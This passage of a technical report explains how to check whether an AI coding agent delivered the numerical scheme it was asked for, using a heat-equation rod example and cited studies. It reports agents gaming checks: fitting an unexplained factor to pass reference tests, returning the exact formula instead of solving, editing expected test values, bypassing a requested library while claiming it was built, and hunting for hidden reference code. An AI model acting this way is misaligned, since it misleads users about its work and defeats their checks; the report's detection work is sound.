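The plane-strain program is a true case of equation solving, and its plot matched the reference. According to Linghu and Wang, the study they cite found the change of model only by comparing the generated code with the reference code.

Plane stress and plane strain models can give similar-looking results. For example, if a plate is held at one end and pulled a fixed distance at the other, with its sides free, the lengthwise displacement away from the ends increases linearly in both models because the user has prescribed its values at both ends. But with a Poisson's ratio of 0.3, the plate narrows by 43 percent more in plane strain than in plane stress, and the lengthwise stress is 10 percent higher. The substitution would therefore show up in a comparison of all the displacements and stresses, but not in a plot of the lengthwise displacement alone.

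A reviewer who reads the two programs side by side doesn't have to guess which output will differ. The formulas for plane stress and plane strain are a few lines long and visibly different. In svb, a compression library in the field report, reading the code also revealed simplified methods that had passed the agent's own tests.

Comparing code can miss a difference that appears only when the program runs, such as a setting that stops a Crank–Nicolson loop after one pass. Two programs that implement the same method correctly can also look quite different, especially if they are in different languages. The tester should therefore use the code to find suspicious differences and the saved values to check whether those differences affect the result.

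### A correction fitted to the reference

An agent that can run the reference during development can adjust its program until its output matches the reference's. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a cosmology project in which a physicist supervised Claude Code as it built CLAX-PT, a program that predicts how galaxies cluster, and tested it against an established program, CLASS-PT. The calculation mainly evaluates integrals and does not step a differential equation through time.

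CLASS-PT contains two versions of the calculation, and the agent chose to implement the simpler one, which treats a certain damping effect as equal in all directions. Six of the outputs needed damping that depends on direction. The agent spent 33 of the project's 57 sessions adjusting coefficients, with errors between 8 and 86 percent. The reference tests showed throughout that something was wrong, but the agent changed the design only after the physicist named the missing effect.

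After the redesign, seven of the nine outputs passed and the other two were off by 1 to 2 percent. The agent multiplied one term by a factor α, tried values from 0 to 1, and found that α = 0.27 brought all nine errors below 1 percent. It then committed the change with every test passing. The project had a written rule against such fudge factors, but the agent treated α as a free parameter of an existing formula.

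Nguyen caught the correction by setting α to zero, which pushed errors above 1 percent in outputs that should not have needed it. Nguyen also asked whether α appeared in CLASS-PT or the theory, and it appeared in neither. The proper fix was three lines of code that applied the direction-dependent damping to the remaining term. All nine outputs then passed without a fitted number.

The agent had fitted α at one set of cosmological parameters and one distance, the same point the tests used. Nguyen argues that the predictions would have been wrong elsewhere. The project did include tests at other parameter values, but the problem was found another way. Because this is one project with one supervisor, it shows that such a correction can pass a reference test, but not how often agents make one.

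A similar patch can disguise backward Euler as Crank–Nicolson on the rod. With 20 intervals and Δt = 0.1, the patch multiplies the diffusivity by 1/(1 − λΔt/2), about 1.0525, where λ = 0.99795 as before. Starting from sin x, the patched program matches the Crank–Nicolson reference to rounding error at every step, because both multiply the sine by the same factor.

Setting the multiplier back to 1 restores the 4.9 percent difference at t = 1. If the tester keeps the multiplier and halves the time step, the patched result is 2.5 percent too low. If the tester keeps the original step but starts from sin 2x, it is 70 percent too high. The tester should choose such extra cases before the comparison and hide them from the agent until it has delivered the program.

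## Tests that the AI agent can see or write itself

The multiplier that disguised backward Euler as Crank–Nicolson worked because whoever fitted it knew the test case. Even without intending to deceive, an agent that can see a test can write a program that passes it without doing what the user asked, and an agent that writes its own tests can end up with tests that fit its program rather than the user's request.

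### How the source term gives the solution away

A manufactured solution is easy to recover because the tester derives all the problem's data from it. Suppose a user gives an agent the rod test with the source term sin(x)(cos t − sin t), the starting temperature sin(x) and both ends at zero. The starting profile suggests trying u = g(t) sin(x). Putting this into u_t = u_xx + s leaves

g' + g = cos t − sin t, with g(0) = 1,

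and the solution is g = cos t. The agent can now deliver a program that evaluates sin(x) cos(t) at the grid points. It passes any accuracy check on this problem and contains no numerical scheme at all.

A manufactured solution without a formula gives better protection than adding a second wave, which only means doing the calculation twice. *Beyond the analytic solution manufacturing for anisotropic elliptic equations* (2026) builds such solutions for equations from plasma physics, computing their values by numerically integrating ordinary differential equations. This is meant to allow more realistic magnetic fields, but it also leaves an agent no simple expression to write down.

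### One pass in ten returned the exact solution

Linghu and Wang measured how often an agent takes this shortcut. Their main experiment used 290 PDEViBench tasks covering the Poisson, Helmholtz, heat, wave and Burgers equations and linear elasticity. A Codex agent running GPT-5.2 attempted each task five times, giving 1,450 runs. The prompt included the source term, the boundary data, any initial state and a guide that prescribed a finite-difference solver. The prompt did not forbid recovering the exact solution.

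In 1,162 runs, the program finished in time and met the accuracy threshold. Linghu and Wang traced each program's output back to the code that produced it and found that 1,037 programs had solved the equation numerically and 120 had evaluated the exact solution directly. The other five ran a solver, in one case on a system with a single unknown, but returned the exact solution instead of the solver's result. If the 125 programs that returned the exact solution are counted as failures, the success rate falls from 80.1 to 71.5 percent.

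The shortcut was most common for the wave equation, where 63 of 179 passes used it, while none of the 48 passes in linear elasticity did. These rates come from one agent running a model that much stronger ones have since replaced, so they are a poor guide to what a current agent would do.

The 1,037 numerical solves may include substituted schemes, because a program that departed from the prescribed formula or time integrator still counted as valid.

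### Rounding errors and no slope

All 125 programs that returned the exact solution had relative errors below 10⁻¹⁴, many orders of magnitude smaller than the numerical solvers' errors. Such errors show no trend in an order test. Computers store numbers near 0.54, the height of the rod's temperature profile at t = 1, in steps of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. The largest errors on three successive grids might therefore be 1.1, 2.2 and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, giving observed orders of −1 and 1. A tester who looked only at the last pair, and not at the size of the errors, could mistake this program for backward Euler. On a log-log plot against step size, the errors would scatter around a flat line, whereas those of a real Crank–Nicolson solver would follow a line with a slope of 2.

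A tiny error does not prove that a program took the shortcut, though. In another of Linghu and Wang's experiments, a program that did solve its equation had an error of only 3.2 × 10⁻¹³. Crank–Nicolson's error also falls to rounding level on functions that the method reproduces exactly, such as t² x(π − x).

A larger error does not rule out the shortcut either. If a program averages a real solver's output with the exact solution, its error is half the solver's error on every grid, so the observed order does not change. A tester who measured only the order would accept the program, even though the error constant would be half the expected value. Linghu and Wang wrote programs that mixed a solver's output with the exact solution in various ways, to see whether their own checks would catch them.

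### Rerunning the program on changed data

Linghu and Wang caught them by giving the program a different problem. They replaced the original manufactured solution u with v = u + w/2, where w is zero on the boundary (for boundary conditions like the rod's) and has a different pattern in space and time. They derived the new source term, initial data and boundary data, and edited only the lines of the program that defined these. The program passed if its new error was at most ten times its original error or one percent, whichever was larger.

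For the rod, u = sin(x) cos(t) and w = sin(2x) cos(3t) give the two-wave function recommended earlier for accepting a solver. With 20 intervals and Δt = 0.01, the root mean square errors at t = 1, relative to the exact solution, are:

| Program | Error on the original problem | Error on the changed problem |
|---|---|---|
| Crank–Nicolson | 0.19% | 0.35% |
| Backward Euler | 0.28% | 0.23% |
| Returns sin(x) cos(t) | 0 | 68% |

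The rerun with changed data exposes the program that returns the old formula. But backward Euler passes, with a smaller error than Crank–Nicolson, because its errors in time and space partly cancel. Changing the data shows whether a program solves the equation, but the tester still needs an order test or a one-step test, preferably on the changed problem, to find out which scheme it uses.

Linghu and Wang first tried the rerun on 45 programs whose type they knew, including the five they had written to hide the shortcut, and it classified all of them correctly. They then applied it to the 90 tangled programs mentioned earlier. Two experts had read these programs and agreed that 42 did not genuinely solve the equation, but they disagreed about 47 others. The rerun showed that none of the 90 returned the exact solution. In the 47 disputed programs, the exact formula appeared only where the code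 calculated the source term and the initial state. A tester who finds the formula in a delivered program should therefore run the program on changed data before concluding that it uses the shortcut.

### A prompt that forbids the shortcut

Linghu and Wang also repeated all 1,450 runs with a stricter prompt that required the agent to discretise the equation, forbade it to construct the exact solution, and stated that near-zero errors from a formula would fail a check of the method. Every program that passed now solved the equation numerically. The overall pass rate fell by only 1.7 percentage points, and 107 of the 125 runs that had returned the exact solution now passed with a numerical solver. The agent had usually been able to write a solver but had taken an easier route that the original prompt allowed.

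The same prohibition held in later experiments with other agents, including Claude Code, and with models from DeepSeek and Google, even when the prompt supplied the exact solution. Across 7,845 passes, nobody found a case where an agent returned the exact solution. The experiments do not show whether the ban or the warning about a check mattered, because the prompt contained both.

Prescribing the method also seemed to produce more general programs. When a guide stated the numerical choices in words, all 80 passing programs were either plainly general solvers or worked on changed data. When the guide left those choices to the agent, six of 77 passing programs worked only on problems that shared a special feature of the original problem. A user loses nothing by naming Crank–Nicolson and forbidding both the exact formula and any unannounced change of scheme. But Linghu and Wang tested only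 the ban on the formula, so it is unknown whether agents would obey the ban on changing the scheme.

### Problems with no formula to return

If the problem has no closed-form solution, the agent cannot return one. All 128 programs that agents wrote for PDEViBench's 32 tasks of this kind solved the equations.

In a further experiment on the same tasks, Linghu and Wang asked for programs that read the problem from an input, so that they could rerun each program on hidden variants without editing it. Some variants made the source 35 percent stronger, raised the boundary value or refined the grid. Others changed a coefficient, the direction of flow or the position of a corner. Of 64 runs, 34 produced a program that passed the original task, and all 34 also passed every variant for their type of problem.

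The choice of variant matters because these equations are linear. If a rod starts at zero and its ends stay at zero, doubling the source doubles every temperature, so a program could store one answer and multiply it by two. Linghu and Wang wrote programs that combined stored answers. The programs passed every test with a stronger source, a new boundary value or a finer grid, but failed all 64 tests that changed the structure of the problem. For the rod, a tester could change how the conductivity varies along it, because rescaling a stored answer can't reproduce the effect of that change.

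A structural change alone is not enough either. Other programs, built to run a solver but return a stored exact answer, passed 24 of the 64 structural tests. They failed every time the source became stronger, so a tester should use both kinds of variant.

Four of the 34 successful programs came from a group of tasks whose statement omitted the definition of the source term. In seven other programs for these tasks, the agent guessed the definition and got the wrong answer. In the four that passed, the agent took the definition from programs written in other runs. An agent's working environment can therefore contain answers that the tester never meant to provide.

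### Tests that agents write for themselves

Agents usually test their programs before delivering them, and a user may receive a long list of passed tests. Hamdi and colleagues studied how far such tests can mislead. They extended FEM-Bench, a benchmark for finite-element programming, to 17 harder tasks. Six models attempted each task five times in each of two agent systems, writing, testing and revising code before submitting it. Of 926 submissions, 249 (about 27 percent) failed an independent evaluation.

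Hamdi and colleagues then looked for weaknesses in the checks behind these 249 failures. Three AI models classified each run, and a fourth settled the 145 cases in which they disagreed. A run could have several weaknesses, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. The last column shows what each might look like for the rod:

| Weakness | Share of failed runs | Equivalent for the rod |
|---|---|---|
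| Tests leave out relevant cases | 73.1% | The agent tests only a starting temperature of sin x |
| Checks are too general | 70.3% | The agent checks only that the rod cools and its ends stay at zero |
| Tests share an error with the code | 28.5% | The expected values come from the same one-pass loop |
| Agent changes the test to fit the result | 12.0% | The agent lowers the expected order from 2 to 1 |
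| Agent changes the code after testing | 6.0% | The agent replaces the linear solver and does not repeat the tests |
| Assertions are too loose | 4.4% | A 5% tolerance accepts backward Euler's 2.4% error |

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol tested a three-dimensional vibration solver only on a cube aligned with the axes, and the solver failed on a distorted mesh. In the same task, GLM-5.2 relied on general properties such as matrix symmetry, and its solver failed the same case. Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and carried the error into both the code and the expected results. In another task, it replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. GPT-5.6 Luna chose a tolerance larger than the displacement it was testing, so a program that returned zero would have passed.

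None of the published examples shows an agent replacing a specified method. The figures therefore describe how agents miss their own errors in general, and only in failed submissions. They do not show how often an agent's tests would fail to detect backward Euler.

General checks can even pass the substitute and fail the requested method. A sensible-looking test for the rod requires that temperatures starting at or above zero never become negative. Backward Euler passes this test, but a large Crank–Nicolson step from a single warm grid point gives a negative temperature, as the comparison with a reference showed. An agent that trusted the test would reject the scheme the user asked for and might replace it with backward Euler.

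Tests written after the code are more likely to share its errors, because a model that infers the program's intended behavior from the code tends to write tests that expect what the program currently does. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an earlier study of short functions, in which tests that models generated from faulty code found about 14 percent of faults, compared with 25 percent for tests not generated from faulty code.

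A user can check the agent's tests by breaking the program on purpose and seeing whether the tests fail, as in mutation testing. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends this especially when the same agent writes both the code and the tests. For the rod, the user copies the program and changes the weights from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1, which turns Crank–Nicolson into backward Euler. The user then runs the agent's tests on the copy. If they all pass, they cannot distinguish the two schemes.

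Even when a program passes many tests, it still needs a check that changing a setting changes the result. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents wrote a version of the text viewer `less` that read eleven command-line options and then ignored them. The fault went undetected through four rounds of audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. A rod solver could likewise accept a setting called `theta`, with ½ for Crank–Nicolson and 1 for backward Euler, and never use it. Changing `theta` from ½ to 1 with Δt = 0.1 should raise the temperature at t = 1 by 4.9 percent, so an unchanged temperature would show that the solver ignores the setting.

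### Giving the tests to a different agent

Hamdi and colleagues also tried splitting the work between two agents. One wrote the program, and the other wrote tests from the task description and decided when to submit. The tester could run the compiled program but could not see its source code. The coder received written feedback and the names of failed tests.

With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 79 of 85 submissions were correct. The estimated chance of three successes in three attempts was 88.8 percent, compared with 84.7 percent when the roles were reversed. When each model wrote code alone in a single response, the figures were 68.8 percent for Astra and 79.4 percent for Fable.

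These results are encouraging, but separating the roles may not be their only cause. The pair could also run and revise its code, which the models working alone could not do. Neither model worked alone in the agent systems, so there is no direct comparison between one agent that tests its own code and two that divide the work.

One run shows how dividing the work can help. Fable's program for a rubber-like material matched an exact solution for uniform stretching to about 10⁻¹¹. Astra, the tester, tried other loads and meshes, and the program failed seven of its 15 tests. After a correction, it still failed four. Astra then shifted every point on the boundary by the same amount. The interior should have shifted equally but did not. Fable traced the fault to a wrong derivative, and the corrected program passed all 27 tests and the independent evaluation.

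The model that writes the best code may not write the best tests. In a separate experiment, Fable wrote correct code in 87.1 percent of attempts, the highest rate among 15 models, but only 49.9 percent of its tests accepted correct code and rejected faulty code, compared with 82.6 percent of Astra's. A user who gives testing to another agent should therefore check that agent's tests too, by deliberately introducing errors into the program. The agent's instructions also need to specify Crank–Nicolson, because tests based only on the heat equation could accept backward Euler.

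### Simplified methods in svb

The svb project in the field report by Li and colleagues comes closer to a substituted method. James Ferguson used Claude Code to write svb, a library that compresses integers for files of DNA-sequencing signals. Its output had to follow an existing format exactly so that other programs could read it.

According to Ferguson, the agent repeatedly tried to implement simplified, incorrect methods instead of the specified ones. It also wrote tests that looked plausible and passed but were not valid. Ferguson caught the simplifications by reading the code at each iteration, but does not say what they were or how many there were. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in the project.

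A natural test of compression code is to compress some numbers, decompress them and check that they come back unchanged. If an agent simplifies the compressor and decompressor in the same way, this test passes even though no other program can read the files. Ferguson's project also compared svb with an established library and with existing files, which tests the format itself.

An agent can still write useful tests if the expected answers come from elsewhere. In the HI.SIM project, the agent designed its own test cases and checks with almost no human help, but it could not decide what counted as correct because the output had to be byte-identical.

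### A perfect score for code that nobody uses

An agent can pass a test with the wrong code even if it did not write the test and cannot read its source. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a table component for web pages as a reusable library. The 222 tests of the component's behaviour ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. GitHub Copilot CLI attempted the task 18 times, with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

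In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other 12, the agents could run the tests and see the name and result of each. Eleven did so and scored 221 or 222. But in seven of those eleven, the demonstration page contained its own version of at least one major function, such as sorting or selection, and the library's version was unused or missing. One run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, though the agent's final message still listed the requested parts as implemented.

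Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the library. In one program with a perfect score, all 29 resizing tests still passed after they removed the library's code for resizing columns. In another, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail.

The task was not numerical, but the same thing could happen with the rod. An agent might put a correct Crank–Nicolson routine in one file and deliver a main program that never calls it. A user who read only the routine's file or tested the routine separately would be satisfied. To check, the user can make the routine return zeros and run the whole program again. If the temperatures stay the same, they come from some other code.

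In these runs, the task explicitly asked for reusable parts, and one version of the prompt told agents to treat the tests as an aid and not as the goal. Two of the three GPT-5.5 runs with that prompt still bypassed the library. But in PDEViBench, a ban on one particular shortcut worked every time. Naming the forbidden shortcut may be more effective than a general reminder, though the two studies differ too much to be sure.

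### Keeping the answers away from the agent

The user should withhold the exact solution, the reference program and the final test cases until the agent has delivered its solver. Putting them in another folder on the same computer may not be enough. In early runs by Hamdi and colleagues, agents tried to find the reference code outside their workspace, so the researchers had to isolate the agents from that code. The agent needs the equation, the name of the scheme and a description of the inputs, and it can have one worked example to use during development.

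Hidden tests should combine features that the agent may have tested only one at a time. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents visible tests of individual features and hid tests that used the same features together. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. For the rod, a hidden test might combine a varying conductivity, changing end temperatures and a source term.

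If the program takes all the problem's data as inputs, as recommended earlier for manufactured solutions, the user can run these hidden cases without editing the program. If a test fails and the agent revises the program, the user needs new data for the next round. In *Building to the Test*, agents that saw only the names and results of tests still reached near-perfect scores without delivering a working library.

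The user also needs to check that the delivered program is the one that was tested. In 15 of the failed runs that Hamdi and colleagues examined, the agent changed its code after testing and submitted the new version without testing it. In one of these, GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after its tests had passed, and the new version gave negative values for a quantity that can only grow. Fourteen of the 15 cases occurred in a system that required the last test run to finish without an error but did not check that the agent then submitted the same code.

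The user can detect changes made after testing begins with a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. The user records one for every delivered file before the first test and compares them again before using the solver. If the agent has changed even one line, the checksums will differ and the user has to repeat the tests. The tests should run on a fresh copy in an empty folder, so that the program cannot read tables of results left over from development.

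## A full acceptance check on a delivered solver

A few checks reject most wrong versions of the rod solver within minutes, and their results show which of the slower tests are still worth running. The user therefore doesn't need to run every test on every delivery. The checks need a definite standard to compare the program against, so the work begins before the agent writes any code.

### Writing a checkable request

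"A Crank–Nicolson solver for the heat equation" leaves a lot open. The agent could start with a few backward Euler steps, split the user's time step into smaller ones, or switch methods when a linear solve fails, and still argue that it had met the request. A tighter version for the rod would state:

| Item | Wording for the rod |
|---|---|
| Equation | u_t = u_xx + s, with s, the starting temperatures and the end temperatures as inputs |
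| Time scheme | Vⱼ = Uⱼ + (Δt/2)(DUⱼ + DVⱼ), with the source term averaged in the same way, at every step including the first |
| Space scheme | Central difference on a uniform grid |
| Expected order | 2 in Δt and 2 in Δx on smooth solutions |
| Time step | The user's Δt, never subdivided |
| Linear solver | Direct tridiagonal elimination, one solve per step |
| Tolerance | Within 10⁻⁹ of a Crank–Nicolson reference on the same grid |
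| Cost | Run time proportional to grid points times steps |
| Failure | Stop with an error message; never switch to another method |
| Departures | Report any change of method before delivery |

*AutoPDE* (2026) describes benchmark tasks in a similar form. Each task file specifies the equation, mesh, finite element type and degree, boundary conditions, solver options, a time limit, and tolerances for accuracy and run time. But the element and solver entries only configure the reference solution, and a submitted program passes on accuracy and run time alone. A user who wants a particular scheme also has to check that the program uses the specified element and solver options.

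### Cheap tests first

The user first records checksums and copies the delivered files to an empty folder. The tests then run roughly in order of cost:

1. Run the program once and look at the numbers. If they are missing or invalid, send the program back, whatever its closing message says.
2. Take one large step from a single warm grid point. If the result matches the requested scheme, continue. If it matches another known scheme, go straight to the source code. If it matches neither, suspect a bug or hidden smaller steps.
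3. Put the program's output back into the requested formula. Anything well above rounding error means that the program solves different discrete equations.
4. Rerun the program on changed data. A large error suggests a stored formula or a changed equation. A small error shows that the program solves the equation, by whatever scheme.
5. Run the order test on a time-dependent manufactured solution, halving Δt and Δx together. If the order is too low, measure time and space separately to find the part responsible.
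6. Count the linear solves and iterations. An unexpected count points to a replaced solver or a loop that stops early.
7. Compare the program with a reference on the user's own problem, with the user's options and time step. This takes the most preparation, but it covers the code that the user will actually run.

The first step matters because a failed program can report success. In one of three trials in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026), a model-written solver hit a singular linear system, filled its output with invalid values and ended with exit code 0, which normally signals a successful run.

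Step 3 has a published counterpart. Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rules to Tools*, supplied agents with a check for a program that had to use Numerov's method, a fourth-order scheme for equations such as u'' = fu. The check put the computed values back into Numerov's own recurrence and allowed a relative mismatch of at most 10⁻⁸. For the rod, the tester saves the temperatures before and after one step and calculates

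Vⱼ − Uⱼ − (Δt/2)(DUⱼ + DVⱼ).

The Crank–Nicolson residual is zero apart from rounding if the code uses Crank–Nicolson with a direct solver. For an initial condition of sin x on 20 intervals with Δt = 0.1, the largest residual is 0.0045 if the code uses backward Euler and 0.00025 if it uses Heun's method. The check needs neither an exact solution nor a reference program.

### Four deliveries for the rod

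Suppose four agents receive the request, and the fourth returns sin(x) cos(t), the solution of the worked example. The changed data and the order test both use the two-wave function, and the order test starts from 20 intervals with Δt = 0.1.

| Test | Crank–Nicolson | Backward Euler | Heun's method | Stored formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm point after one step of 0.1 | −0.337 | 0.241 | 42.2 | 0.995 |
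| Error on changed data, Δt = 0.01 | 0.35% | 0.23% | 0.34% | 68% |
| Order from the first two grids | 1.98 | 0.90 | Unstable | 0.00 |
| Linear solves per step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first program passes every row. The user can accept it once it also matches the reference on the real problem.

Backward Euler fails at the warm point, and the value 0.241 is enough to identify it. The order test confirms this, since the observed order rises from 0.90 towards 1 on finer grids.

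Heun's method is also easy to detect with a large step, but with a step of 0.01, its error on the changed data is almost the same as Crank–Nicolson's. It would also pass the order test if the tester shrank Δt with Δx² to keep the runs stable. A user who tests only with small steps could accept Heun's method and discover the substitution only when a production run blows up.

The stored formula gives 0.995, which is cos(0.1), whatever the starting temperatures. Its rounding-level error on the original problem would not be enough to reject it, because a genuine spectral method can be that accurate on a smooth solution. *AutoNumerics* (Du, Sun and Yang, 2026), which presents a system of agents that choose and write their own solvers, reports a relative error of 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ on a two-dimensional Helmholtz problem.

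### Which test exposes which substitution

The table covers the five kinds of substitution from the start of the report. Its entries apply when the tester runs each test with a time-dependent function, both large and small steps, and an independent reference.

| Substitution | One run against a manufactured solution | Order test | One-step test | Benchmark | Reference | Work count | Changed data |
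|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-order scheme | May expose | Exposes | Exposes | May expose | Exposes | May expose | Misses |
| Different scheme of the same order | May expose | May expose | Exposes | May expose | Exposes | May expose | Misses |
| Different solver inside the scheme | Misses | May expose | May expose | Misses | May expose | Exposes | Misses |
| Changed model or parameter rule | May expose | Exposes | May expose | May expose | Exposes | Misses | May expose |
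| No solver | Misses | May expose | Exposes | Misses | Exposes | May expose | Exposes |

A single run can distinguish between schemes of the same order if the tester picks a function that the requested scheme reproduces exactly, such as t² x(π − x) for Crank–Nicolson. An order test catches a same-order substitute only if the substitute becomes unstable, as Heun's method does.

The one-step test can also miss some substitutions. Crank–Nicolson and the implicit midpoint rule give the same result on the plain rod, so the tester has to let the conductivity depend on temperature to tell them apart. The test can miss a lower-order formula at one end of the rod if the starting temperatures are flat there.

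When the agent swaps one exact linear solver for another, the temperatures do not change, and only the work count can reveal the swap. If an iterative solver stops too early, the leftover error may lower the observed order or show up in a single step.

The order test exposes a changed model only when the tester measures errors against an exact solution rather than by self-convergence. A benchmark may also miss the change. For example, the plate's stresses are the same in plane stress and plane strain.

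A program that returns the formula for a benchmark's exact solution, instead of solving the problem numerically, gets a perfect result on that benchmark. A work count may miss this if the program also runs a solver but discards the result, as five programs did in the main experiment by Linghu and Wang. An order test may miss a program that averages a solver's output with the formula.

No single test in the table detects every substitution, but the one-step test, the order test and the work count together do. The first two take little time on a rod. For a large three-dimensional code, where each refinement takes a lot of computing time, the tester might run the order test on a small domain and use the reference comparison for the first few steps of the real problem.

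### Bug or substitution

Both a bug and a substitution justify sending the program back. After the agent fixes a bug, the tester repeats the failed test. But a substitution raises doubts about the agent's account of the whole delivery, so the tester should check the other named choices too.

The best numerical evidence for a substitution is a clean lower order together with the error constant of a known scheme. On y' = −y, the error divided by Δt approaches 0.184 for backward Euler, 0.368 for the planted bug that stopped the loop one step early, and 0.037 for the program with weights changed to 0.4 and 0.6. The order alone can't distinguish these programs, because all three show first order as Δt shrinks. For more certainty, the tester can check the stability function at several large steps, because an accidental mistake is unlikely to reproduce another scheme's factor at all of them.

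An error that does not shrink, or an order that settles at a fraction such as 1.5, usually indicates a bug. The wrong denominator among the earlier planted mistakes gave an order of −0.02. However, a changed model also leaves an error that does not shrink, so the tester should check for a different coefficient or a missing term before blaming a bug. The test problem can also produce a fractional order. Dovelos simulated the electric field around a heart catheter, where the solution is singular at the edges of the electrode. FEniCSx, a widely used finite-element package, gave an observed order of 1.09 with quadratic elements on a mesh without extra refinement at those edges, although the code was correct. A singularity cannot explain a fractional order when the manufactured solution is smooth.

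Convergence does not rule out a bug either. Dovelos put five one-line bugs into a correct solver for the catheter problem, whose electrical impedance should be 93.95 ohms, and ran each version on three grids:

| Bug | Computed impedance in ohms |
|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 |
| Only the bottom face of the electrode switched on | 390.9 |
| Conductivities of tissue and blood exchanged | 136.7 |
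| Geometric weight for a round electrode missing | 0.393 |
| Factor of 2π missing from the current | 590.0 |

In all five cases the changes between successive grids shrank steadily, so they would all have passed a self-convergence study. So would a program by the language model Qwen 3.8 that set the electrode voltage but never used it in the equations. The impedance it computed was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 million. Dovelos notes that a manufactured solution would have revealed the error.

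Dovelos caught all six with a certificate. The solver returns its electric potential, a second routine supplies a current that conserves charge exactly, and a small independent checker uses the two to calculate guaranteed bounds on the impedance. The checker also compares the boundary values with the written specification, which is how it caught the insulated boundary, an error of only 0.2 percent. Such a certificate is strong evidence that a program has solved the right equation, but it doesn't identify the scheme, because a correct solution can pass whichever scheme produced it. It currently works only for linear steady problems, so it could not check the rod's time stepping.

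### Confirming the finding in the source code

If the test results look like backward Euler, the tester can check the right-hand side of the code's linear system. Crank–Nicolson builds it from U + (Δt/2)DU, while backward Euler uses U alone. If the code has both terms but a weight of 1 where ½ should be, the tester can correct the weight and repeat the order test. If second order returns, the error may well have been a typing mistake. If the code has no DU term on the right-hand side, and the matrix and comments fit backward Euler throughout, the agent wrote a different scheme.

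A changed equation is easier to detect automatically in software that builds equations from standard parts. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) relies on this in MOOSE, where every physics or boundary object in an input file adds a fixed term to the equation. A program can therefore reconstruct the equation from the file and list the terms that are missing or extra compared with the request. Dovelos cites a multiphysics benchmark in which such a comparison found the wrong equations in 39 to 40 percent of generated input files. The time integrator is not a term in the equation, so the tester has to check it separately.

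### Fallback branches

A program can contain the requested scheme, pass every test with it, and still use another scheme on the user's problem. In Python, the relevant lines might look like this:

```python
try:
    V = solve_tridiagonal(left, right)
except Exception:
    V = U + dt * D(U)
```

When the linear solve fails, this program takes a forward Euler step and continues without a message. On a smooth test problem the solve never fails, so the forward Euler step never runs.

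According to *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, such code tends to suppress errors and keep running in a degraded state that the output does not reveal. The paper links this to broad exception handlers, optimistic return values and tests that cover only the case where everything works. It argues that ordinary code review often misses this pattern because human programmers produce it less frequently.

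Nonlinear problems have more places where such a branch can occur. If conductivity depends on temperature, each Crank–Nicolson step requires Newton's method or a similar iteration. An agent may add a fallback that uses the conductivity from the start of the step, which avoids the iteration but makes the scheme first order in time. The solver bank in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* sensibly lists these two versions of Crank–Nicolson as separate solvers.

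To find fallbacks, the tester searches the code for exception handlers, checks of convergence flags, and lines that replace invalid values. The tester then forces a failure, for example by making `solve_tridiagonal` raise an error, and runs the program, which should stop. If it prints temperatures anyway, another method has produced them. A counter in each branch shows how often the user's own problem triggers the fallback.

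Some fallbacks keep the same scheme. If an iterative solver fails and the program solves the same linear system directly, the temperatures stay the same and only the computing time and memory use change. The user may welcome such a fallback, provided the program records it.

An agent can also switch methods during development. In AutoNumerics, one agent proposes ten candidate schemes and another writes programs for the best five. If repairs keep failing, the system discards the code and starts again from scratch. It also adjusts the time step when a fine-grid run fails. These choices are reasonable when the user wants any accurate solver, but if the user has named a scheme, each restart could change it, so only tests on the final version count.

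### An audit of 71 solvers

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* assembles 71 standard schemes for eight families of equations and audits them with three checks. The checks, ordered "from cheapest to most citable", are self-convergence, manufactured solutions, and a comparison with published reference data from PDEBench, a benchmark for machine learning on differential equations.

In the manufactured-solution tests on Burgers' equation, two first-order solvers had observed orders of 0.99 and 1.00, and three second-order solvers had orders from 1.97 to 1.99, as expected. Two of the second-order solvers, Lax–Wendroff and MacCormack, had the same order, 1.99, and their errors on the finest grid differed by only about 2 percent. The audit is good evidence that each program solves Burgers' equation at the stated order, but it could not have revealed that one of these two solvers had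 been swapped for the other.

The collection also shows that a solver's name is weak evidence of its method. `geometric_multigrid_vcycle_fv` actually uses the conjugate gradient method, with a direct solver as a fallback. `weno5_rusanov_ssprk3_pos` uses second-order MUSCL reconstruction instead of fifth-order WENO. The paper lists the real methods beside the names, but a user who chose a solver by its name would get a different method. The manufactured-solution test for the first solver's equation could not have caught the mismatch, because it tested the spatial formula with one tightly converged linear solver. Measuring how the solver's work grows on successively finer grids would be more likely to catch it. For the second solver, an order test on a smooth one-dimensional flow should show second order rather than fifth.

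### Giving agents prepared checks

Ning and colleagues tested whether ready-made checks help agents repair scientific programs. Two groups of agents, all running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, received the same faulty programs and written descriptions of each check. Both groups could run Python. One group also received a working implementation of the checks.

On 15 tasks from the scientific coding benchmark SciCode, with two attempts per task, the group with prepared checks repaired 29 of 30 programs and the group with written rules repaired 26. The group with prepared checks did better on three tasks and worse on one, and the groups tied on the other 11, so the difference could easily be chance. In an earlier set of 12 tasks, each group repaired 13 of 24 programs.

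On differential-equation tasks, agents scored 24 of 24 with prepared checks and 23 of 24 without. The agents with prepared checks also wrote 31.2 percent less output, a clearer effect than the difference in scores. On the 15 SciCode tasks, however, their programs and checks used 87 percent more processor time.

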